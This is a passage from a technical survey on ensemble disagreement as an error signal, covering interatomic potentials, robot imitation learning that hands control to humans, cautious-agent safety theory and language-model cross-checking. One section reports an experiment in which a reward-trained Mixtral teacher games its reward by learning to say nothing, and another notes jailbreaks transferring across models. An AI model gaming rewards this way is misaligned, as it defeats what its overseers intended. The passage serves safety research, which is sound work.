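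Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They estimated uncertainty from each molecule's distance to the training data in the network's internal representation. On new molecules from the same dataset, coverage was within 3 percentage points of its target, while an uncorrected committee of four networks was off by 12 or 13. They then trained a potential only on molecules without fluorine and tested it on molecules with fluorine. The 90% intervals covered the true energy 26% of the time, even though they were on average 3.7 times as wide as those for fluorine-free molecules.

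Even when the assumption holds, coverage can also be poor for part of the data, including the hard configurations that matter for an alarm. If 900 of 1,000 configurations are easy and the intervals cover 97% of those 900, they can reach 90% coverage overall while covering only 27 of the 100 hard ones.

A better signal makes coverage more even. Kermode (2026), in *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, measures how far a potential's fitted parameters would move if one training configuration, with all its energies and forces, were left out. This is called a jackknife. A linear potential doesn't need refitting to find the answer. For a single training value with error r after the fit, the error without that value in the training set would be

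r / (1 − h)

where h, the leverage, measures how strongly the value pulls the fit towards itself. An error of 0.1 with a leverage of 0.8 becomes 0.5, so the potential matched that value closely only because it had trained on it. Kermode combines these shifts into an uncertainty for each atom's force and sets the overall scale by conformal prediction. On silicon, regions meant to cover 90% of forces covered 87% with a 223-parameter potential and 90% with a 5,476-parameter one. Coverage was also close to its target on cracks, which the fit had not included, but the smaller potential's regions were too narrow for screw dislocations.

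The method failed on point defects. The larger potential underestimated the formation energies of three kinds of interstitial by 0.37 to 0.60 eV, and the intervals were too narrow. Every defect in the training data came from a hot simulation, but the test used defects at rest. Leaving out one hot snapshot hardly changes the fit when the others share its bias. Kermode measured the bias from the training labels and added it to the uncertainty, which brought coverage close to its target. Kermode made this correction after the defect results were known, so it still needs a test on new material.

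When a result depends on several predictions, giving each its own interval can make the intervals very wide. To cover ten quantities at once with 90% probability, each interval would need about 99% coverage. Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, instead build one joint region that accounts for how the errors vary together. Separate intervals ignore that errors partly cancel in an energy difference, which is often more accurate than either energy.

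### Committees of different architectures

Changing the committee's members can change how a signal ranks predictions, whereas rescaling and conformal prediction leave the ranking unchanged. For their committee of eleven published potentials, Liu and colleagues recommend trusting configurations with a disagreement U below 1 eV/Å. In most of their datasets, the typical force error of the configurations that passed was at most 0.1 eV/Å. A stricter cutoff of 0.3 eV/Å halved this figure.

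They applied this rule to an alloy of molybdenum, niobium, tantalum and tungsten. None of 17,654 configurations exceeded the cutoff, so they trained a small potential using only labels from the published potentials instead of DFT. Its force errors matched those of a potential trained on DFT labels, at about 119 meV/Å, but its energy errors were larger, at 7.3 meV per atom compared with 5.7.

Models with different architectures can still make the same errors, because general-purpose potentials often learn from the same public databases. For example, the training data of MACE-MPA-0, a widely used model, includes all the data used to train its predecessor, MACE-MP-0. Liu and colleagues cite reports that such potentials show systematic softening, a tendency to underestimate how steeply the energy rises as atoms move away from their resting positions. If most committee members have this bias,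 comparing their predictions will not reveal it.

Their results allow a rough estimate of how correlated the members' errors were. By the formula for correlated errors, eleven equally accurate members with independent errors would disagree by more than three times the error of their average. U was only about as large as that error, which corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.5. The estimate is rough because U weights its members and uses each member's worst atom. It suggests that the errors were less correlated than those of the silicon networks, which had a correlation of 0.85, but still far from independent.

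The datasets used to validate U across materials all came from one DFT approximation, PBE. A committee can score well on them and still share all of PBE's errors. *Errors that matter* (2026) describes an ensemble whose members were trained on data from several reference methods. The ensemble was calibrated against measurements such as lattice constants and cohesive energies. Its disagreement therefore reflects some of the uncertainty about DFT's own errors, which are often the main reason simulations differ from experiment. The measurements cover simple materials and molecules, so the calibration may not hold for more complicated ones.

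### The extrapolation grade

If every committee member makes the same mistake, their predictions agree and comparing them won't expose the error, but the configuration may still be visibly unlike the training data. *Active learning of linearly parametrized interatomic potentials* (Podryabinkin and Shapeev, 2016) introduced a measure of this difference, the extrapolation grade.

A linear potential describes each configuration by a list of m numbers, b, and predicts the energy as a weighted sum of them. From the training data, an algorithm called MaxVol picks m lists, the active set, that together span as large a volume as possible. (This criterion is known as D-optimality.) Any new configuration is then a mixture of the active set, and its grade γ is the largest coefficient in the mixture, ignoring signs:

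b = c₁b₁ + … + c_m b_m

γ = max |c_k|

A linear potential predicts a configuration's energy by combining the active set's energies with the same coefficients that express the configuration's descriptor in terms of the set's descriptors. The grade γ is the largest of these coefficients in absolute value, so no single error in the active set's energies is magnified when γ is at or below 1, while a γ of 5 multiplies one of the errors by five. If the active set is (1, 0) and (0, 1), a configuration described by (0.5, 0.7) has a grade of 0.7, and one described by (2, 0.3) has a grade of 2. Replacing (1, 0) with (2, 0.3) would double the volume the active set spans, so a grade above 1 means that the configuration lies beyond what the set covers.

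Computing the grade requires only one potential, and *The MLIP package* (2020) describes software that does this during a simulation. Each atom's surroundings can also be graded separately, which *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes as more sensitive than grading the whole configuration. *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (Lysogorskiy et al., 2022) extended the method to another family of potentials, including non-linear ones. Memory can limit the method's use. *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys* (2026) reports that one tool ran out of memory on a dataset of over 100,000 structures with 16 elements.

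Users often set a second limit at about 10 and treat anything above it as too extreme to trust. This limit is a convention, and the same grade can mean very different things for different potentials. On the same tungsten configurations, Shuang and colleagues found grades of around 100 with a 15-term potential and up to about a million with a 945-term one. When they trained the larger potential on mixed data, the grades ranged only from 0.1 to 10, so a limit of 10 would have caught almost none of the configurations.

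*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review, reports that Lysogorskiy and colleagues found the grade to correlate fully with a committee's largest deviation. If this were always true, the grade would save computing time but catch no errors that the committee misses. In the uniform tungsten test, however, it did catch such errors. But many of the atoms it flagged had very small errors, because a model can still be accurate on unfamiliar atoms.

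The grade's main weakness is that MaxVol keeps only the extremes of the training data. Suppose a single number describes each configuration, and the training data cluster around 1 and around 10. The active set is the configuration at 10, so a new configuration at 5 has a grade of 0.5, although no training data lie near it. This explains why the grade missed a quarter of the unfamiliar configurations in the mixed tungsten test.

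Shuang and colleagues graded each configuration against each cluster of training data separately, instead of against all the data combined, and kept the lowest grade. In a two-dimensional example, a point between three clusters had a grade of 0.76 on the combined data but at least 2.34 against each cluster, so the new rule flagged it. On a fractured block of tungsten, the rule flagged many more atoms along the fracture, and those atoms had larger errors. The test measured errors against forces from another learned potential because the block was too large for DFT.

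### Distance in the internal representation

Hu and colleagues averaged a network's internal description of each atom over the whole configuration and measured the distance to the ten or so nearest training configurations. Unlike the extrapolation grade, this distance can detect a gap in the middle of the data, because it depends on the nearest neighbours rather than the extremes. The average distance was 3.8 for new molecules without fluorine and 13.9 for those with it. A cutoff at the 90th percentile of the calibration distances separated the two groups clearly, so the distance worked as a warning even though the conformal intervals built on it had failed.

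But the distance can also be small when the prediction is bad. Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, used the distance to look for simulations in which a molecule had settled on a surface differently from the DFT result. It did about as well as chance. They suggest that a molecule keeps nearly the same neighbours in the representation after sliding to another site.

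Both novelty measures also depend on what the potential can represent. It represents the two ions in the earlier cutoff example as isolated atoms. If the training data includes isolated atoms, the distance is zero and the extrapolation grade gives no warning either.

### Bayesian networks and shallow ensembles

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each of its parameters instead of a single value. Drawing several sets of parameters gives several predictions, and their spread is the estimate of uncertainty. The exact distribution is impractical to compute for all but very small networks, so researchers approximate it with a simpler one. Fisher and colleagues warn that approximations built around a single good set of parameters are especially prone to overconfidence.

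*Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compared two Bayesian neural networks with a committee of five networks on titanium dioxide. With the full dataset, the typical energy error was 6 meV per atom for the committee and 21 for each Bayesian network. With a fifth of the data, the errors were 35 for the committee and 54 and 77 for the Bayesian networks.

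In the small-data test, a network variant called radial was the least accurate but the best calibrated on average, so anyone choosing an alarm by calibration would have picked it. Yet it made some very large errors with very low stated uncertainty. These errors showed up in the negative log-likelihood, a score that includes half the square of the ratio of the error to the stated uncertainty. A prediction that is off by 20 times its stated uncertainty adds 200 to the total. The radial network averaged 58 on this score, where lower is better, and the committee averaged −3.3.

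Shallow ensembles, whose members share everything but the last layer, need less compute, much like Beck and colleagues' heads. Kellner and Ceriotti propose a version that is trained both for accuracy and for disagreement that matches its errors.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles*, Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025) trained a potential with an ensemble of 64 outputs on small organic molecules. The variance of its predictions was 0.09 for carbon tetrafluoride, whose elements were in the training data. Chlorine was not in the training data, and the variance was 62 for carbon tetrachloride but only 3.2 for hydrogen chloride. Variance also rose with molecular size, but unevenly, and was 0.82 for a chain of 13 carbon atoms and 0.45 for a chain of 15. Such an ensemble can detect an unfamiliar element, but these figures don't show how well it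 ranks errors among unfamiliar molecules.

### Training the uncertainty estimate in advance

Most of these estimators learn from a few thousand examples of one kind of material. Schmid and colleagues instead trained theirs on large databases, the biggest with more than ten million structures, hoping they would work on new systems without further training. They left two general-purpose potentials unchanged and added one of three estimators: representation distance, a network that predicts its own error range, or a shallow ensemble. They tested these on the energy with which molecules stick to surfaces, using seven datasets unlike the training data.

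The rank correlation between stated uncertainty and error reached 0.76 on some datasets and was negative on others. A negative correlation is worse than no signal, because it directs reviewers to the better predictions. The shallow ensemble had negative correlations on four of the seven datasets with the weaker potential and smaller database, and on one with the stronger potential and larger database. The remaining failures involved medium-sized organic molecules, which were furthest from the training data. The stated uncertainties were also badly calibrated on the new datasets.

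Further training on the two hardest datasets, which contain 2,651 and 987 adsorption energies, made all the correlations positive. It was significantly better than using the estimator unchanged in 7 of 12 comparisons, and better than training from scratch in 5, and it was never significantly worse. Like the PROBE classifier, this training requires DFT results for the new system. Training in advance may reduce the number of DFT results needed, but on unfamiliar chemistry a researcher still needs some to find out whether the correlation is positive.

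### Which remedy suits which cause

| Why the committee misses the error | What can catch it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement is too small by a similar factor everywhere | rescaling, conformal prediction | errors on configurations unlike the labelled ones |
| Members extrapolate alike beyond the training data | extrapolation grade, representation distance | wrong predictions on familiar configurations |
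| The training data has a gap in the middle | a separate grade for each cluster, representation distance | differences that the potential does not represent |
| No setting of the parameters fits the data | jackknife with a calibrated scale, a committee built to expose misspecification | a bias common to all training configurations of one kind |
| Every member lacks the same feature | a member with a different architecture | features that no available potential has |
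| The DFT labels contain numerical errors | DFT with tighter settings | errors of the DFT approximation |
| DFT itself is inaccurate | members trained on several reference methods, experiments | materials without a trustworthy measurement |

An error that all committee members share on a configuration resembling the training data can go undetected by every automatic signal in the table. The members agree, the grade is below 1, the distance is small, and the conformal interval is narrow because similar configurations in the calibration set had small errors. Only a new reference calculation on an unflagged configuration would reveal such an error.

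If the labels themselves are wrong, that calculation also has to be better than the ones that produced them.

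## Agents that ask a human when their models disagree

Robotics researchers use committee disagreement to decide when a human should take over from a machine. The human takes the place of DFT, but a bad prediction is harder to reverse than in materials science, where a researcher can rerun the simulation, because the robot may already have collided with something.

### EnsembleDAgger

In imitation learning, a controller called the novice learns to copy an expert's actions. If it trains only on the expert's runs, a small mistake can take it into a situation the expert never entered, where it has no data and will probably make a larger mistake. To collect the missing data, DAgger (dataset aggregation), a 2011 method, lets the novice control part of each run, records what the expert would have done in the situations that come up, and retrains the novice on all the data so far. This is a form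 of active learning, but the novice may crash while collecting the data.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used a committee of neural networks as the novice to make such crashes rarer. At each time step every network proposes an action, and the method computes the mean proposal ā and the variance σ², which is the square of the disagreement. The novice carries out the mean action only if

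‖ā − a_exp‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

where a_exp is the expert's action, and τ and χ are thresholds that the researchers choose. Otherwise the expert acts. Menda and colleagues call the condition on τ the discrepancy rule and the condition on χ the doubt rule.

Suppose five networks propose torques of 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The mean is 0.50 and the variance is 0.0002, so with χ = 0.001 the novice passes the doubt rule. If the expert would have applied 0.90, the squared difference is 0.16, and with τ = 0.05 the expert takes over. The discrepancy rule catches an error the networks agreed on, but it needs the expert's answer to do so, and applying it at every step is like running DFT on every configuration. Only the doubt rule can save the expert's time, because it can be checked without that answer.

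The doubt rule treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous because experts usually stay away from danger, so a situation unlike any in their runs is more likely to be near it. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this conflates familiarity with safety, and that the rule fails where an expert must often pass close to danger to do the task.

They first compared the rules on an inverted pendulum, which a motor has to keep balanced. The novice had ten networks, and the expert was a formula. When both rules let the novice act in the same share of possible situations, the situations allowed by the doubt rule were concentrated around the training data, while those allowed by the discrepancy rule were scattered, because even a poor novice sometimes matches the expert by chance. In a further test with fixed thresholds, the researchers did 30 runs of six training rounds each and counted a run as a failure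 if it reached a state from which the expert could not recover. The doubt rule had no failures with χ = 0.001. The discrepancy rule had some at both of the thresholds tried, and the stricter threshold slowed learning.

HalfCheetah, the harder test, is a simulated two-legged runner with six control signals. The novice had five networks, and the expert was another trained network. For the same loss of performance during training, the doubt rule produced a better novice than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules together gave the best performance during training and, in one setting, a slightly better novice. HalfCheetah has no clear definition of failure, so the running score served as a proxy for safety.

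### Newer triggers in driving and robotics

EnsembleDAgger is now used mostly as a baseline. ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 successor, adds an estimate of risk. The robot requests help when its policies disagree or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) tested both methods in a driving simulator. In one run, the car ahead turned suddenly and the committee's variance gave no warning. In another, with a better-trained agent, the variance triggered a request on a curve that the agent could already handle. These examples are hand-picked, but the overall results are consistent with them. After 2,000 steps of expert control, agents trained with EnsembleDAgger succeeded in 60% of test drives and those trained with ThriftyDAgger in 58%.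 The researchers' own method reached 82%, close to the expert's 84%. Their method trains a network on past expert control to predict where the agent's action would differ from the expert's. Like the PROBE classifier for potentials, it learns from labelled errors instead of measuring disagreement. The expert was a trained network throughout, so the study doesn't show how real people would cope with the requests.

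*MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did use human operators. A robot arm had to push a cube past a line on a lower or an upper shelf. For each trigger, the team collected about two minutes of human control per task, retrained the robot and ran 50 trials per shelf. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 100 recorded runs without human help. Each signal could flag half of the runs, and a run's first request for help counted as well timed if the run later failed and the request came at a stage relevant to that failure.

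| What triggered the human's corrections | Success, lower shelf | Success, upper shelf | Well-timed first requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 52% | 48% | – |
| Random choice of moment | 62% | 60% | – |
| The operator's own judgement | 72% | 68% | – |
| Disagreement among three policies | 84% | 68% | 60% |
| Disagreement among one policy's overlapping plans | 82% | 72% | 72% |
| MoE-DAgger, which tracks the phases of the task | 84% | 78% | 80% |

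With 50 trials per figure, differences of a few points mean little. Still, the robot learned at least as much from the moments selected by committee disagreement as from those the operators chose. Disagreement worked less well as a warning of failure. Of the 50 runs it flagged, 41 failed, but 65 of the 100 recorded runs were failures, so flagging 50 at random would have caught about 32. It gave timely warning of six of the seven collisions but of only 10 of the 35 runs in which the robot didn't push the cube far enough.

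A signal from outside the policy can do better. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model to estimate from camera images how much of the task is complete. The human takes over when the estimate drops or stops rising. On four real-robot tasks, two rounds of corrections raised the average success rate from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger, which often interrupted runs that were going well. Each task had only 20 trials per round. Progress drops or stalls only after something has gone wrong, and Li and colleagues accept that this limits the method where failures are dangerous or hard to recover from.

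### An imitator that uses the lowest probability

None of these experiments guarantees anything about the next situation an agent will meet. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) considers an agent that has to learn in a world that never resets. Earlier theory had assumed repeated episodes, so the damage from a mistake in one episode did not carry over to the next.

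The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, the person it is copying. Each candidate has a weight and assigns a probability to every action in every situation. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so candidates that predict badly lose weight.

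The imitator then keeps only the plausible candidates. A candidate stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier candidates, where α is a small number chosen in advance. Suppose four candidates have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and α is 0.1. The third stays because 0.15 is about 16% of 0.95, the combined weight of the first three, but the fourth is dropped because 0.05 is only 5% of the total.

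For each action a, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives it. It spends the leftover probability θ on asking the demonstrator to choose:

p(a) = min_π π(a), θ = 1 − Σ_a p(a)

| | Action A | Action B | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Candidate 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Candidate 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With two actions, the probability of asking is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities for A, here 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This gap measures disagreement, but unlike a standard deviation, it doesn't shrink when more candidates agree with the majority.

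If candidate 1 is the true model, the demonstrator would take B 30% of the time, while the imitator takes it unprompted only 20% of the time. The imitator also asks the demonstrator 20% of the time, and the demonstrator picks B in 30% of those cases, so the total probability of B is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26. As long as the true model is among the plausible candidates, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it was under the demonstrator, so an action the demonstrator would never take has zero probability.

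### The guarantees on queries and harm

If the true model has starting weight w, it stays among the plausible candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. When w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, this lower bound is 99%.

The guarantee on queries limits the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over all time. With |A| actions,

E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The probability of asking must therefore fall towards zero, but the total number of questions need not be finite. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind and still ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps. The bound is also too loose to give a useful idea of when questions will become rare, since s is about 5 × 10¹⁵ with two actions and the values above.

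The guarantee on harm concerns any event that would have had a small probability p over t steps if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Apart from a small correction, the probability that the imitator causes it while the true model remains plausible is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s / 27p)]³

The bound shrinks to zero as p does, so an event the demonstrator would never cause stays impossible. For other events, it shrinks so slowly that over 1,000 steps with the same values, it falls below 1 only if p has millions of zeros after the decimal point. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether a better bound is possible, and call the worst-case dependence on w a weakness.

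In a toy example, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients and did much better than its bounds. The 531,441 candidate models always included the true one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions, and no client quit over bad recommendations.

### When the true model is not on the list

All three guarantees assume realizability, meaning that one candidate matches the demonstrator exactly. They therefore don't cover misspecification, the failure that makes committees of potentials agree on a wrong answer.

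Without the assumption, the guarantees fail. Suppose the demonstrator would never take action B, but every plausible candidate gives B a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, as in the table. The imitator then takes B without asking a fifth of the time. More data may make this worse, as with misspecified potentials, because the imitator stops asking if only one candidate remains plausible.

The assumption that the true model is on the list is easier to accept when the list is longer. The theory allows infinitely many candidates, such as every program that runs within a certain time, with more weight on shorter programs. But a longer list gives the true model a smaller starting weight, which loosens the bounds. Someone also has to set α well below this weight without knowing what it is. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that in many settings no candidate will match the demonstrator exactly. They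 think it plausible that a close approximation would keep bad events unlikely, but they have not proved it.

### The pessimistic agent

An agent that only imitates can't do better than its demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier designed a similarly cautious agent that pursues rewards. It considers the highest-weighted models of the world, enough to make up a share β of the total weight, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across those models.

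Suppose three world models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 for one action, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 for another. The first action has the higher average, but the pessimistic agent takes the second because that action's lowest predicted reward is 0.5 instead of 0.

Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so it has a mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's expected reward in that draw is sufficiently higher than the agent's worst case, or if that worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

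They also proved that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The proof uses a world-model that matches the truth until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Before the event, this model and the true one predict the same observations, so it keeps its weight relative to the true one and the agent keeps considering it. The worst-case reward for causing the event is therefore zero, and the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

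Nobody has to describe the event in advance, which is the main attraction for anyone worried about unforeseen disasters. But the theorem applies equally to harmless novelties, and it offers no protection once the event has happened. It also assumes that the true world is among the candidates.

### How an optimiser exploits an averaged imitator

Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalising it for straying from an imitator of human text. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy π from the imitator b:

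KL(π‖b) = Σ_a π(a) ln[π(a)/b(a)]

The KL divergence of the agent's policy π from the base policy b is large when π often takes actions that b considers unlikely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that limiting this divergence fails as a protection if b is a full Bayesian imitator, which takes a weighted average of its candidate models' probabilities instead of the lowest one.

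In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator that averages several candidate models can rule out few actions, so it gives some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take. Suppose three equally weighted candidates give a harmful action probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.003. The average is 0.001, so a policy that always takes the action incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9, which a limit of 10 would allow. Using the lowest of the three probabilities instead of the average would make the penalty infinite.

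By their theorem, after some simple event happens for the first time, a policy with nearly the highest possible reward can have a small total penalty. The limit on the penalty depends on the length of the program needed to describe the event, the reward and one further number, not on the demonstrator's behavior. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

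They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher and earned rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a total penalty limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. Most of the penalty came from the first few silences, because after those Mixtral also predicted silence. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons. In this experiment, an optimiser exploited a simple behaviour that an imitator had failed to rule out, although Mixtral isn't a true Bayesian imitator and the result was only bad teaching.

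Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring the penalty against an imitator that uses the lowest probability any plausible model gives each action. If the true model is plausible, this penalty is always at least as large as the penalty against the demonstrator. The agent should ask for help if this leaves it with no permitted action.

### From the theory to a real committee

Nobody can run these agents as defined, except with very simple lists of candidates, because updating the weights of every possible program would take an impossible amount of computation. The obvious substitute is a committee of a few neural networks. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the committee covers every relevant explanation of the data.

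The results from potentials support their reluctance. The thirty silicon networks, for example, were closer to variations on one hypothesis than to thirty different ones. If three such networks give a harmful action probabilities of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, an agent using the lowest-probability rule takes the action 20% of the time and asks a human only 2% of the time. With a more varied committee, one inaccurate member can make the agent ask constantly. In the theory, such a member would lose weight and drop out, but ordinary committees have no such weights.

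Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a related method that does work with a handful of models. In its most cautious form, the method draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it divided by the models' average. For the three candidates in the table, A is drawn 70% of the time and accepted six times in seven, so its overall probability is again 0.6. B's is again 0.2, and the method abstains with the remaining probability of 0.2.

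This version doesn't need a true model. One safe model is enough, because the ensemble is never more likely to produce an unsafe output than its safest member is. But the members may all be unsafe on the same input, and Kalai and colleagues note that a single jailbreak prompt often works on many language models.

The method also has difficulty with long outputs. If the models' probabilities overlap by 0.8 at each word, their overlap over a 100-word answer is about two in ten billion, so the method will almost always abstain. It works better for short answers such as yes or no, where the probabilities of models that agree also overlap.

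## Disagreement between language models as a sign of error

Researchers have mostly tested disagreement between language models on questions with short answers, because they can check those answers against an answer key. They have measured it by asking one model the same question repeatedly, by asking several models, and by having a second model score the first one's answer.

### Repeated answers from one model

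Language models pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Self-consistency takes the most common answer, and many systems use that answer's share of the total as a measure of confidence. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. If p_c is the share of answers with meaning c, the entropy is

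H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year the United States entered the Second World War. If six answers are 1941, three are 1942 and one is 1917, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten are 1942, the entropy is zero and the self-consistency is 100%, even though the right answer is 1941.

Confident errors of this kind can be common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of runs. In 48% of those high-agreement runs, the majority answer was wrong. Across all of the model's runs, the figure was 52%, so high agreement hardly reduced the risk of error.

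Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, but the largest model had the lowest. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini chose the same answer text in every order for only 35% of questions.

These models are now old, and in most runs they were asked to answer without step-by-step reasoning. With such reasoning, the error rate among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. In a small check, Claude Opus 4.7, a newer Anthropic model, still showed high agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

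Repeated answers are more useful for deciding how many samples to draw. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the answers agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors. But asking the same model again can't reveal a mistake it makes every time.

### Answers from several models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether other models disagree with such mistakes. They measured how similar two answers are in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical, and calculated

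own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

cross-model difference = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the panel's

The signal is the cross-model difference minus the model's own variation. For example, if a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.40 to the panel's answers, its own variation is 0.05, the cross-model difference is 0.60, and the signal is 0.55. The subtraction isolates the disagreement that repeatedly sampling one model would miss.

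The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks. They compared two answers from each model with ten answers from one model, so both methods used the same number of answers. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Disagreement separated right from wrong less well when the model's own answers varied. It was most informative for tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions.

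Different models make less correlated errors than one model asked repeatedly, but the difference is moderate. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. A majority vote over 32 answers from one model was right on 43% of 30 competition mathematics problems, while a vote over one answer from each of four models was right on 70%. Some of that gain could have come from adding stronger models, but different models still beat one repeated model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on the same problems when Liu held the panel's size and its members' accuracy fixed.

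### One model scoring another's answer

A second model need not write an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give it the question and the first model's answer, and calculate how improbable it finds that answer. Their measure is cross-model perplexity:

CMP = exp[ −(1/T) Σ_t ln p_v(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here x is the question, y_t is the t-th of the answer's T tokens (words or pieces of words), and p_v is the probability the second model gives that token after reading the question and the earlier tokens. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. The second model only has to read the answer, which takes much less computation than writing one. Nobody has to train it or supply correct answers.

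Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with at most 8 billion parameters each. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy, which measures its uncertainty about each token. In one pairing, the average perplexity was 154 times as high when only the first model was wrong as when both were right. The first model's entropy was nearly the same in both cases.

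The advantage was smaller or absent on other tasks. On grade-school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.62 for cross-model perplexity and 0.58 for the model's own entropy. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the model's own entropy did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). When Qwen2.5-7B scored Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions with a supporting text, the AUROC fell to 0.42, meaning that perplexity tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same task. The two models were almost equally accurate on this task, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared gaps in knowledge. Perplexity can also be high because the second model would have worded a correct answer differently.

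A long answer can have low perplexity even if one of its tokens is very improbable. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and one has a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is only 1.39. This may contribute to the weak result on mathematics, where the answer includes the working. It can't be the whole explanation, because scoring only the final number was no better for deciding which problems to send to a stronger model.

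Having the second model solve the problem itself worked far better on mathematics. For pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, checking whether the two answers matched had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. On MMLU the two methods were about equal. However, the second model in some of these pairs was much stronger. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the mathematics problems and Llama-1B solved 37%, so a disagreement between them usually meant that Llama was wrong. A user who can run Qwen on every problem might as well use its answers.

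### False agreement and coverage

Disagreement can only expose an error that the other model doesn't share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this fails. Two checkers judge the same false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement, the share of false claims that both accept, is

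FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would have, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Coverage is the share of the better checker's errors that the other checker exposes by disagreeing:

C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

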